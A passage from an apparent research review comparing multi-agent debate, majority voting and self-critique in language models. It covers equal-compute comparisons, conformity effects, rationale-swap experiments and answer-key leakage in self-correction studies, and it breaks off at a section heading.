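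They also tried to improve debate by adding more voting. In one variant, a copy keeps its answer if it matches the last majority answer. In the other, a copy adopts the last majority answer with 30 per cent probability. After two rounds of decentralised debate, Qwen averaged about 76 per cent with either variant, still slightly below the plain vote.

The version that freezes every correct answer did far better, averaging 82.9 per cent after five rounds. Because it needs the answer key, this figure is only an upper bound on what debate could gain by never losing a right answer. The bound is generous, since a copy that guessed at random among four options, without any reasoning, would end up with the right answer 82 per cent of the time if it had a first try and five more and its answer was frozen once correct.

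### Comparisons at equal cost

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) is the most thorough comparison of debate and voting that gives both methods the same number of responses. It covers 23 open models from eleven families, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In each debate, three agents answered and then revised twice, producing nine responses. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

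Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on the multi-subject exam MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Compared with the nine-answer vote, however, debate showed no statistically significant difference on arithmetic, GSM8K or MMLU, and it scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a matched study of open models, similarly found that debate beat voting only slightly on average and that its wins and losses largely cancelled out.

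Whether debate and voting use the same amount of compute depends on how it is measured. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, the two methods generated nearly the same number of tokens. But debaters also read one another's responses, and with that reading included, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting. It also took 1.6 times as long. If tokens read and tokens written count equally, the fair control would be a vote over roughly thirty answers instead of nine.

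Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had made debate look worse than it was. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the transcript of a debate grows every round. For five models that write long rationales, the transcript left no room for a reply, so the agents returned empty answers, which the scoring script counted as wrong. Debate trailed voting by 1.8 points across the grid before the correction and by less than 0.1 afterwards. Older comparisons that ran long debates with small context windows may contain the same error.

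Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 per cent before discussion to 87.2 after one exchange, then stayed flat through the fifth round. This pattern fits better with agents that settle on an answer after seeing the others' responses once than with a debate in which objections and replies gradually expose a mistake.

### Debates that lose ground

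Debate can also make a group's vote less accurate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compares the vote before and after two rounds of discussion in ten groups of three agents, using various mixtures of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 per cent. Debate again had the advantage of more computation, since the agents had given three times as many responses by the final vote as by the first.

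The effect of debate seems to depend on the model's strength. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, stayed within a point of their starting vote on every benchmark, while three copies of Llama lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points on each. In Choi and colleagues' decentralised layout, Llama's two-round debates never scored below a single copy, but they did score below the vote on most benchmarks. The two studies therefore agree that debate between copies of Llama usually does worse than voting.

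The group with one agent of each kind is an exception. Discussion raised the accuracy of its vote from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent on MMLU and from 86.8 to 90.2 per cent on GSM8K. The two weaker agents had been outvoting GPT-4o-mini, and discussion partly corrected this. They may have followed its arguments or simply deferred to it. Either way, the user would have done better to ask GPT-4o-mini alone, which scored 82.6 per cent on MMLU and 93.2 per cent on GSM8K.

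### Changes that have helped debate

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* has some of the best results for debate so far, which come from two changes to the method. The first makes the starting answers more varied. The model writes ten candidate answers, and a simple procedure picks five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five was right from 79 to 91 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74 to 90 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B.

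This selection weakens the majority by design. If eight of ten candidates agree, the five debaters may still start with three different answers. Agents that only counted answers should do worse as a result, but debate from these starts beat the ordinary vote in 11 of 16 comparisons (two models on eight test sets). This is some evidence that the agents use more than the count, though the improvement could come just as easily from their own second look at the question as from their peers' arguments.

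The second change has each agent state its confidence, from 0 to 10, with its answer. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches the agent to give high numbers when it is right and to take account of the numbers it reads. With both changes, debate beat the vote on all eight test sets for both models. The gains were usually one to three points, but reached seven on formal logic with Qwen and six on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Llama.

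Debate generates six times as many responses as voting in this comparison. Ten candidates and four rounds of revision by five agents make thirty responses, while a vote among five agents uses five. The debaters also had extra training, so a fair control would let the trained model vote. An ablation (a run with one component removed) partly controls for this by training agents to pick the best answer from their peers without rewarding calibrated confidence. The authors write that debate with confidence beat this version on every dataset, but it did worse in 5 of the 16 comparisons in their table. Some of the benefit probably comes from training on the task.

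Mixing model families is another popular remedy, and it once looked like the most dependable one. Ferreira and colleagues tested it at equal cost with 80 teams of three different models, comparing debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models in the same proportions. Debate scored 1.04 points lower than voting, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.52 to 1.61, and the gap was similar on a second sample of questions. Debating teams often did much better than their best member, but so did the votes. In the 19 cases where a debating team beat its best member by ten points or more, the average gain over that member was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for voting. Mixing models is therefore a good idea, but voting is enough to get the benefit.

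Ferreira and colleagues found one exception, in which debate beat the equal-cost vote. Five-agent teams of four models, with the weakest model used twice, gained 2.8 points on MMLU. Given how many configurations they tested, this one win could be luck. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports another exception, a mixed-model system that scores 54.0 per cent on GPQA, against 52.5 for a simple vote of independent agents. The percentages fit a 198-question test, on which the gap is three questions.

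A simple formula explains why variety helps both methods. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, treat each response as a noisy estimate of the truth. If any two of $N$ responses have correlation $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five responses with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7 independent responses. As the number of responses grows, the value approaches two and never passes it.

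Nguyen and colleagues conclude that agents should not read every response. Before each round, another model selects the responses that disagree most with one another and with the last majority, and passes them on unchanged. The agents also see the last majority answer and a score for how certain each peer's model was of its answer. On four small models, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than with voting. The gain was largest for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and came mainly from arithmetic and GSM8K, kinds of question on which voting had beaten debate in Choi and colleagues' tests. As in that earlier evaluation, the vote gets one answer per agent and the debate gets several, so the extra computation may account for part of the gain.

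The selecting model only ensures that agents read a minority view, without assessing which answer is right. If accuracy rises when agents read more dissent, the content of the dissent may be the cause. But the same prompt also contains the majority answer and the certainty scores, and either could change an agent's answer on its own.

Training is the most direct way to make agents better critics. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer mathematics problems and three more to criticise and correct the answers. The training signal for a critic is

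$$2\,(\text{correct} - \text{acc}_G) + \text{length reward},$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of the three first answers that were right. A critic who is right when everyone else was wrong earns 2 before the length term, and one who repeats a unanimous right answer earns nothing.

Training raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.9 to 41.9 per cent in the same debate format. The trained critics corrected a wrong consensus on 19.6 per cent of questions, slightly more than the 18.5 per cent for untrained critics. Replacing the special signal with an ordinary one lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The special signal should make little difference mathematically, because $\text{acc}_G$ is the same for every answer a critic might give to a question, so subtracting it doesn't change, on average, which answers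 the training favours.

Pulici and colleagues report the average accuracy of the critics but no voting result, and they write that they have not yet tested the method against voting at an equal budget. The debates generate about 34,000 tokens per question. The study shows that training improved a debate, but not whether that debate beats a vote.

### Vote or consensus

Most of the studies above end the debate with a vote, but agents can instead negotiate until they agree. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that the better method depends on the size of the model. With models of about 8 billion parameters, voting did clearly better, because agents under pressure to agree tended to adopt the first or dominant line of argument even when it was flawed. With models of 30 billion parameters or more, consensus generally did better. The study attributes this to larger models finding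 and correcting errors in one another's arguments. If so, the gain is the kind that the weak form of the claim about reasons predicts, but better accuracy under consensus isn't direct evidence that the models corrected one another's errors.

A final vote can also discard a right answer. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports 1,754 debates among three models from different companies. The majority was right in 74.3 per cent of them, and in another 10 per cent a single dissenter was right and lost the vote. A perfect rule for spotting those cases would therefore reach 84.3 per cent, but that too is an upper bound that requires the answer key. The most useful single cue for spotting a correct dissenter was the difference between the scores given to the two sides' reasoning. So the reasoning seems to contain some information that counting answers leaves out, even when the debaters fail to act on it.

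### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model Ferreira and colleagues tested has 109 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active at a time. Choi and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4, and the strongest model in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* is GPT-4o-mini. All are far behind the frontier reasoning models of late 2026, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

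The evidence on whether debate beats voting for stronger models is mixed. The consensus result in legal reasoning favours debate among larger models. Ferreira and colleagues also found that, when the debaters had very different personas, debate with their largest model beat a vote using the same amount of compute by four points on MMLU and two on CommonsenseQA, though they call this result an anecdote. GPT-4 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen showed no such advantage. The most effective method in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments was long reasoning by one model, followed by a vote. Debate may help less when a model already checks its own work at length.

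GSM8K and similar benchmarks are poor tests of whether debate beats voting for frontier models, because these models already answer almost every question correctly and debate has little left to improve. A useful test would need questions that the models still often get wrong, and it would have to give voting as many tokens as debate, including those spent on hidden reasoning.

### Why a win over voting would not settle the cause

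If debate repeatedly beat voting by a clear margin while using the same amount of computation, averaging and extra computation could not fully explain the improvement. Better reasons would be one of several remaining possible explanations.

Agents might be deferring to whichever peer sounds most certain, as the confidence experiments train them to do, or to a stronger model, as the mixed groups in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* may have done. Speaking order also has a large effect. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that letting the agent with the true answer speak last improved debate by up to 22 per cent, although changing the order adds no new facts. Since nobody knows the true answer in advance, they propose measuring how far independent roles agree and treating the role with the highest consistency score as the one with the truth. This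 method again uses agreement as evidence.

In the debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran, agents went from wrong to right in 7.6 per cent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 per cent. These figures don't show whether debate improved the agents' reasoning either, because agents that merely copied a reliable majority would also correct more answers than they spoiled.

When debate does worse than voting, the result is just as hard to interpret. Agents may share good arguments and still do worse, because the exchange makes their remaining errors more alike. Individual answers could then be better supported while the group's final answer is no more accurate. To find out why agents changed their answers, an experimenter has to change the messages themselves, for instance by keeping a peer's answer but replacing its rationale with irrelevant text.

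## Experiments that change what the models tell one another

Suppose an agent that answered "the United Kingdom" to the Tolkien question reads a peer's message, "Bloemfontein, so South Africa", and switches to South Africa. It may have switched because of the word "Bloemfontein" or merely because a peer disagreed. It might also have switched on a second attempt without reading any message. To separate these causes, an experimenter keeps the question, the models and the number of rounds fixed and varies only the message.

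| What the agent reads before it answers again | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | The effect of a second attempt |
| Peers' answers only | The effect of knowing what others chose |
| Peers' answers and rationales | The effect of reasons, when set against answers only |
| Rationales about unrelated problems | The effect of extra text |
| A rationale with an error put into it | The effect of what the reasons say |

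### Answers without reasons

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three of these messages directly. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. For 1,040 of those, each copy answered again once with each message. It started from the same first answer each time, in separate calls, so that no message could influence the response to another. All figures are percentages.

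| Condition | Copies that changed their answer | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Accuracy of the vote, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9 | 76.22 |
| No peers | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.35 |
| Peers' answers only | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.18 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.35 |

Individual accuracy rose by nine points between the first answers and the full exchange. Answering again without seeing peers' answers accounts for 5.3 of those points, seeing the answers for 2.3 and reading the peers' reasoning for 1.4. Without the no-peer condition, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of debate. The majority vote was no more accurate after the full exchange than in the no-peer condition. The full exchange changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57 per cent more tokens.

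Thirty-seven per cent of copies changed their answer with nothing new to read, partly because the models' answers are unstable. On GPQA, repeated calls with an identical prompt gave different answers in 22 per cent of pairs. The wording of the request also matters. Copies changed 9 per cent of their answers when the prompt simply asked them to answer again, and 17 per cent when it asked them to reconsider.

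Seeing peers' answers without the reasons had a clear effect even on copies that had kept their own answer when asked again. In 960 of those 3,277 cases (29 per cent), the copy switched to a peer's answer. The switches went from wrong to right 349 times, from right to wrong 295 times and from one wrong answer to another 316 times. *Who Convinced Whom?* reports the same effect in a small open model.

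A further 487 copies kept their answer both when re-asked and when shown only their peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer when they could read the reasoning. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. If peers' reasons mainly helped copies recognise the truth, more of this group should have become right than wrong. Some will have switched by chance, because the model is unstable and each condition samples it afresh, and chance switches would hide part of any advantage. Still, the group became slightly less accurate. The 1.4 points that reasoning added overall must have come from copies with less settled answers, nearly all of which had also changed their answer in one of the other two conditions.

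Nguyen and colleagues found some evidence that the reasons matter. Accuracy fell consistently when they replaced their message-selecting model, which reads the rationales, with a rule that only discards duplicate final answers. However, the rule also made mistakes such as treating two ways of writing the same answer as a disagreement, so not all of the loss came from ignoring the reasoning.

### Rationales about the wrong problem

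A peer's rationale also lengthens the prompt, which can help or harm a model whatever the text says. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, controlled for this with irrelevant rationales. Ten copies of one model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In one condition, each copy read its nine peers' answers, confidence scores and rationales before revising. In a second, it read rationales that copies had written for unrelated problems. In the third, it saw only its own previous answer.

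The experiments used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and two tests. GSM-Hard puts large, unusual numbers into grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Hard takes questions from five technical subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other row below uses 100 questions. The figures are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

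| Test and model | Single answer | Peers' rationales | Unrelated rationales | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

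Peers' rationales never did better than having no peers. They beat unrelated rationales in only one row, by 1.3 points. In the largest sample, Qwen on GSM-Hard, unrelated rationales did better by 4.4 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated rationales were coherent solutions, so a copy may have picked up something useful from them, such as a way of setting out arithmetic. That could explain why they helped Qwen a little on GSM-Hard, but not why rationales about the right problem did worse, since those contain worked arithmetic too.

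The experiment's main limit is that peers' rationales were very short. The prompt asked for at most four lines, and the software passed on only about 140 tokens of each rationale, roughly a hundred words. A solution with several steps and long numbers could lose the step that mattered. A copy would then receive its peers' answers with only fragments of the reasons, so the experiment is weak evidence about how complete arguments would fare. The paper's error margins are also too narrow for the smaller samples, because the paper counts three runs over the same 100 questions as 300 separate questions.

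Preliminary tests with other models gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6 per cent on GSM-Hard with peers' rationales, 59.0 with unrelated ones and 63.0 with none. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, scored 90 per cent on MMLU-Hard with peers and 87 without, but 72.0 on GSM-Hard with peers and 73.6 without. These results also come from 100 questions per test, so the only gain from debate amounts to three questions.

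### How much of the agreement is conformity

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, use the term "blind conformity" for a minority that drops its own reasoning to join the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna report something similar, with up to 85.5 per cent of agents adopting the majority answer from the previous round. Their text describes these agents as having abandoned their own reasoning, but captions in their appendix show that the measure counts every agent whose answer matches the majority, including those that never switched. The 85.5 per cent comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where 87.2 per cent of the agents already agreed before they had read anything from one another, so agents that ignored one another could have scored about as high.

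The difference in agreement between conditions is better evidence of conformity. On GSM-Hard, 73.0 per cent of Qwen's copies ended on the same answer without peers, and 83.5 per cent did after reading peers' messages. For Llama, the share rose from 46.5 to 67.6 per cent. Both models showed the same pattern on MMLU-Hard, and reading peers' messages did not make the vote more accurate in any of these cases. Two peers produced part of the effect, raising Qwen's agreement on GSM-Hard to 78.4 per cent.

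Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often a team's vote was wrong even though at least one of its ten copies ended with the right answer. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one copy was right on 53.0 per cent of questions and the vote was right on 20.7 per cent, a gap of 32.3 points. They attribute such gaps to copies giving up correct answers under the influence of their peers.

The gap is a poor measure of that influence, because ten varied guesses on a four-option test will usually include the right one. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger without peers for all three models. Llama's was 41.7 points without peers and 24.3 with them. Agents that conform give the same answer more often, so fewer right answers are left to be outvoted.

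On GSM-Hard, by contrast, Ministral's gap was well above the 18.7 points it had without peers, but this doesn't look like conformity either. Only 26.5 per cent of its copies matched the previous majority, and in the last round they abandoned 70 per cent of the right answers they held. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that in 56 of the 100 cases that Ministral solved without peers but failed with them, most copies had been right at the start, so following the majority would have kept them right. Unrelated rationales caused a similar but slower decline, which suggests that this model handles long prompts badly whatever they contain.

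Reducing conformity is useful only if models still switch from wrong answers to right ones. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention that discouraged models from adopting their peers' answers, whether or not those answers were right. It reduced both harmful and beneficial switches and had no detectable effect on accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a controller to choose which peers each model reads, based on how similar their conclusions and reasoning are.

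### The same answer with a different rationale

In a debate, a model sees a peer's answer together with the reasons for it, and the answer alone influences the model. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only the rationale. In their system, one call to a model proposes an answer and a rationale from source passages. A second call, the verifier, reads the passages and the proposed answer, then gives its own final answer and a yes-or-no judgement on whether the evidence supports it. The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both roles.

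The 400 questions come from three datasets, and most need several facts in sequence, like the Tolkien question. For each question, the verifier received the same passages and proposed answer five times, each time with a different rationale. One corrupted version swapped a key name, place or date, which in the Tolkien example would mean replacing Bloemfontein with Cairo. Another supported a different answer, which could mean arguing from Oxford to the United Kingdom. The table gives percentages. Changes are measured against the verifier's output for the original rationale and shown as a range across the three datasets.

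| Rationale | Accuracy on MuSiQue / HotpotQA / 2Wiki | Support judgement changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 / 69.0 / 78.0 | 3–14 | 1–3 |
| Original | 52.0 / 68.0 / 77.0 | – | – |
| Harmless paraphrase | 51.5 / 68.0 / 77.0 | 1–4 | 0–1 |
| Detail swapped | 48.0 / 68.0 / 66.0 | 34–55 | 2–15 |
| Points to another answer | 48.5 / 62.0 / 60.0 | 35–51 | 9–30 |

Adding the original rationale changed accuracy by at most one point. The verifier already had the evidence and a proposed answer, so the rationale had little to add. An agent without the evidence might benefit more from a peer's reasons. False rationales had a larger effect, especially on 2Wiki, where many questions compare two things and so there is an obvious alternative answer to argue for.

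The judgement of support changed far more than the answer, but it is also an output of the model, and its name is misleading. The passages and the proposed answer were the same in all five versions, so a verifier that assessed only whether the passages supported the answer would have given the same verdict every time. Zhang and Wu split the verdict into three on 100 HotpotQA questions to see what it depended on. With corrupted rationales, the verifier judged the answer supported in 84 to 90 per cent of cases, the rationale faithful in 11 or 12 per cent, and the output as a whole supported in 9 to 12 per cent. The overall verdict followed the quality of the rationale, even when the verifier accepted that the evidence supported the answer.

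A change in this verdict can therefore be correct, because a system should reject a rationale that names the wrong city if a user will read it. The prompt also included an instruction to consider the rationale's faithfulness. Without that instruction, corrupted rationales changed the verdict in 10 to 22 per cent of cases and paraphrases in no more than 2.5 per cent. So the content still mattered, but the instruction accounts for much of the headline effect.

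Zhang and Wu had people check a sample of 50 outputs. The main annotator saw the question, evidence, answer and rationale but not the model's verdict. In 20 cases, the verifier had withdrawn its support after the rationale was corrupted, and the annotator agreed with 19 of those rejections. In 10 others, the verifier had accepted a corrupted rationale, and the annotator rejected 9 of these or marked them unclear. The verifier's rejections in this sample were far more trustworthy than its acceptances. Zhang and Wu deliberately included many difficult cases, so these figures don't measure the verifier's overall accuracy. Mistakes of this kind also occur in unaltered rationales, and a separate check of 100 found them in 11.

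The effect also depends heavily on the model that reads the rationale. On HotpotQA, corrupted rationales changed the verdict in 75 to 77 per cent of cases with a Qwen verifier, 28 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 2 to 8 per cent with a DeepSeek reasoning model. The DeepSeek model may have ignored the rationale and judged support directly from the passages, in which case it would also benefit little from good rationales.

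### Reasons that change while the answer stays

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found a similar split between answers and reasons in debates over 50 survey questions about politics and society. These questions have no correct answer, so the study can show whether debate changes the models' responses but not whether it improves them. Committees of two or three recent models chose an option, wrote a paragraph defending it and then replied to one another. Each model was prompted to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

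The tone of the instructions had a large effect on what the models said about one another's arguments. They strongly agreed with a peer in 71 to 96 per cent of replies under friendly instructions and in 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones. But in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons, a model's choice on its last turn was the same as at the start. Many of these debates had little disagreement to resolve, however. Even under neutral instructions, the models strongly agreed with their peers in about two thirds or more of replies.

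In one test, Qian had a model rate its own earlier statement on a seven-point scale just before replying, once after reading the peer's argument and once after neutral filler of about the same length, to separate the effect of the argument's content from that of its length. When the two members had been disagreeing, the argument lowered Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but Qwen still gave its original option almost all the probability. The rating from another model, Inkling, rarely changed.

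In one debate, for example, two models both completely rejected the idea that university matters more for boys than for girls. One challenged two of the other's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other accepted both corrections, rewrote its statement to concede the point about rights, and kept its answer. The answer evidently didn't depend on those two reasons alone. A debate can therefore improve a rationale without changing the answer, and accuracy scores wouldn't reflect the improvement.

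### When the minority is right

If arguments sway models more than the number of peers who hold an answer, a lone agent with the right answer should often persuade a mistaken group. Hao and colleagues tested part of this by using the answer key to build sets of four peers. When no peer was right, GPT-4o answered 5.6 per cent of questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 14.0 per cent with one correct peer, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. The first correct peer added about 8 points, while the next two, which turned the minority into a majority, added about 75.

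In an ordinary debate, a copy that starts with a wrong answer may have no peer with the right one. This was true of 49 per cent of the copies that began wrong and kept their answer when asked again. Another 11 per cent faced a correct majority. Only the remaining two fifths or so had a chance to learn from a correct peer that had no majority behind it.

Logic puzzles should suit a minority better, because one agent can show another that its answer leads to a contradiction. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, agents work out whether each player in a story is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. They discuss one player at a time and may then revise their answer about that player. Agents that entered a round in a correct majority left it with the right answer over 97 per cent of the time. For agents that entered in a wrong majority, the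 figure was 34.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0 with GPT-5 mini and as low as 3.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These rates aren't limited to rounds in which some agent had the right answer, so they probably understate how often a correct dissenter persuades the others. Even so, stronger models correct a shared mistake much more often than weak ones.

This study gives less clear evidence on whether sound arguments persuade because they are sound. When GPT-5 mini gave arguments that a grading model rated highly, its teammates finished with the right role 80 per cent of the time on eight-player puzzles. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did so, the figure was 93 per cent. The paper attributes this difference to weaker agents being unable to tell which arguments are good. GPT-5 mini had weaker teammates, which fits that explanation, but they might have done worse on these puzzles whatever they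 read.

With debate, the share of four-player puzzles that groups solved completely rose from 17 to 69 per cent, and the share of eight-player puzzles rose from 3 to 36 per cent. The experiment did not test agents going through the puzzle again alone, one player at a time, which could help a great deal by itself. In the GPT-4o results, a second attempt alone produced most of the individual gain, so it would be rash to credit the whole improvement on these puzzles to the exchange of arguments.

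### Content against headcount

Hao and colleagues also compared how often agents switched to the correct answer with how often they switched away from it, adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's starting answer. If only that number mattered, the two rates should be about equal.

| What the copies read | Wrong copies that adopted a peer's right answer | Right copies that adopted a peer's wrong answer | Difference |
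|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 33.1% | 24.4% | 8.8 points |
| Answers and reasoning | 40.4% | 32.1% | 8.3 points |

The copies switched more readily to right answers than to wrong ones, so they weren't simply counting peers. Some of the difference could still come from headcount, because the adjustment accounts for how many peers share an agent's own answer and not how many support each alternative. But the copies preferred right answers even when they saw no reasons. A model can sometimes recognise a right answer when it sees one, as the private critique term in *Learning from Self-Debate* allows. Adding the peers' reasoning raised both kinds of switch by seven or eight points and left the difference about the same. Reasons made GPT-4o more likely to change its answer, with no sign that they made it better at judging when to do so. Each difference is uncertain by about five points either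 way, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in judgement.

In debates among copies of GPT-4o or small open models, the number of models backing an answer has more influence than the content of their arguments. Content still matters, since a false detail can change a verifier's verdict and a good objection can make a model revise its reasons. But these experiments provide little evidence that peers' reasons make the group's answer more accurate than a second attempt without peers. This is compatible with the weak form of the claim about reasons, which predicts no lasting gain where the exchange doesn't improve the support for an answer.

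Models that reason at length may be harder to sway. Copies of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode changed only 2 to 6 per cent of their answers in each round of debate, and on MMLU-Hard most changes that affected correctness were from wrong to right. The DeepSeek reasoning verifier was also hard to mislead with a bad rationale. If this holds for stronger models, conformity will be less of a problem, but models will also have fewer opportunities to correct one another.

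## Self-critique without new information

Hao and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o answer disputed questions again with nothing new to read, and their scores rose by 5.3 points. In self-critique, the model also looks for faults in its first answer, but any gain still has to come from knowledge or skill it already had and failed to use.

### Early gains and the answer key

In *Self-Refine* (2023), a model answers, gives feedback on its answer and revises it, repeating the last two steps until a stopping condition is met. The method needs no training. Much of the feedback concerns quality rather than truth, such as whether a chatbot's reply is engaging. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the method's original average gain at 20 per cent, with only modest gains in mathematics.

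*Reflexion* (2023) adds a signal from the environment. After each attempt the agent learns whether it succeeded, writes a short note on what went wrong, and reads the note before trying again. The paper reports gains of 22 points on simulated household tasks, 20 per cent on HotpotQA and up to 11 per cent on programming problems. Tests can provide the signal for a program, but quiz questions have no such check, and Huang and colleagues pointed out that the signal for reasoning questions came from the correct answers.

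Using the answer key to decide when to stop revising can make a harmful procedure look helpful. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and its revisions would fix 10 of the 30 wrong answers and spoil 14 of the 70 right ones. If it revises every answer, it ends with 66 right. If a script checks each answer against the key and sends back only the wrong ones, it ends with 80. The critiques of the wrong answers are identical in both cases, and the scores differ only because the script prevented the 14 losses.

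Huang and colleagues ran the same critique method with and without this signal, for up to two rounds. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | With labels | No labels, one round | No labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
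| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Even the gains made with labels are weak evidence that critique helps. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, a guesser who started from GPT-3.5's answers, learned which were wrong and picked at random among the untried options would reach 81.9 per cent after one round and 87.9 after two. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7, so its critiques beat guessing by less than two points. GPT-4 ended at 85.5, while a guesser starting from its answers would have reached 91.0. GPT-4 tended to keep its first answers, which limits improvement when a label has shown them to be wrong.

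Without labels, GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse on CommonsenseQA to the wrong options, which usually look somewhat relevant, so a request to review the answer nudges the model towards one of them. Rewording the request didn't help. Even with the best of three wordings, GPT-4-Turbo scored half a point lower than with its first answers on both tests. Nobody graded the rationales, but in arithmetic a right answer that turns wrong must have picked up a faulty step, so the reasons for those answers got worse too.

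Two further checks weakened the case for critique. The first used a writing task in which the text must include a given list of concepts. *Self-Refine* had reported a rise from 44 to 67 per cent, but its feedback prompt explained the task better than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 per cent and critique lowered them to 75.1. The second check compared methods that used the same number of model calls. One round of critique takes three calls. Using three calls to generate separate answers and take a vote raised a slightly older GPT-3.5 from 76.7 to 82.5 per cent on GSM8K. With nine responses each, voting scored 88.2 per cent and multi-agent debate scored 83.0.

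### Finding an error and repairing it

A model that revises badly may be unable to find its mistake, or may find it but be unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected reasoning traces written by language models, some with a logical mistake, and asked other models to find the mistake. The models generally struggled, even when the mistake was unambiguous. When the researchers supplied the mistake's true location and had the model go back to that point, accuracy rose on all five reasoning tasks.

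So finding the error seemed to be the bottleneck. But telling a model where the error is also tells it that there is one. A model reviewing its own work has to decide that first, and this is where Huang and colleagues' models went wrong. Still, a repair at a known location is at least the right kind of change, because it replaces a faulty step in the rationale, whereas a model that only picks another option may leave that step in place.

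Finding errors has remained hard. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when given the reference solution. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from 2025, found 52 per cent of the mistakes in the traces that Tyen and colleagues collected.

In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research on when self-correction works. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone, though a few tasks are exceptionally well suited to self-correction. Correction worked well with reliable external feedback, and large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples) could also enable it. The newer studies mostly concern fine-tuning and the well-suited tasks.

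### Tests from 2025 and 2026

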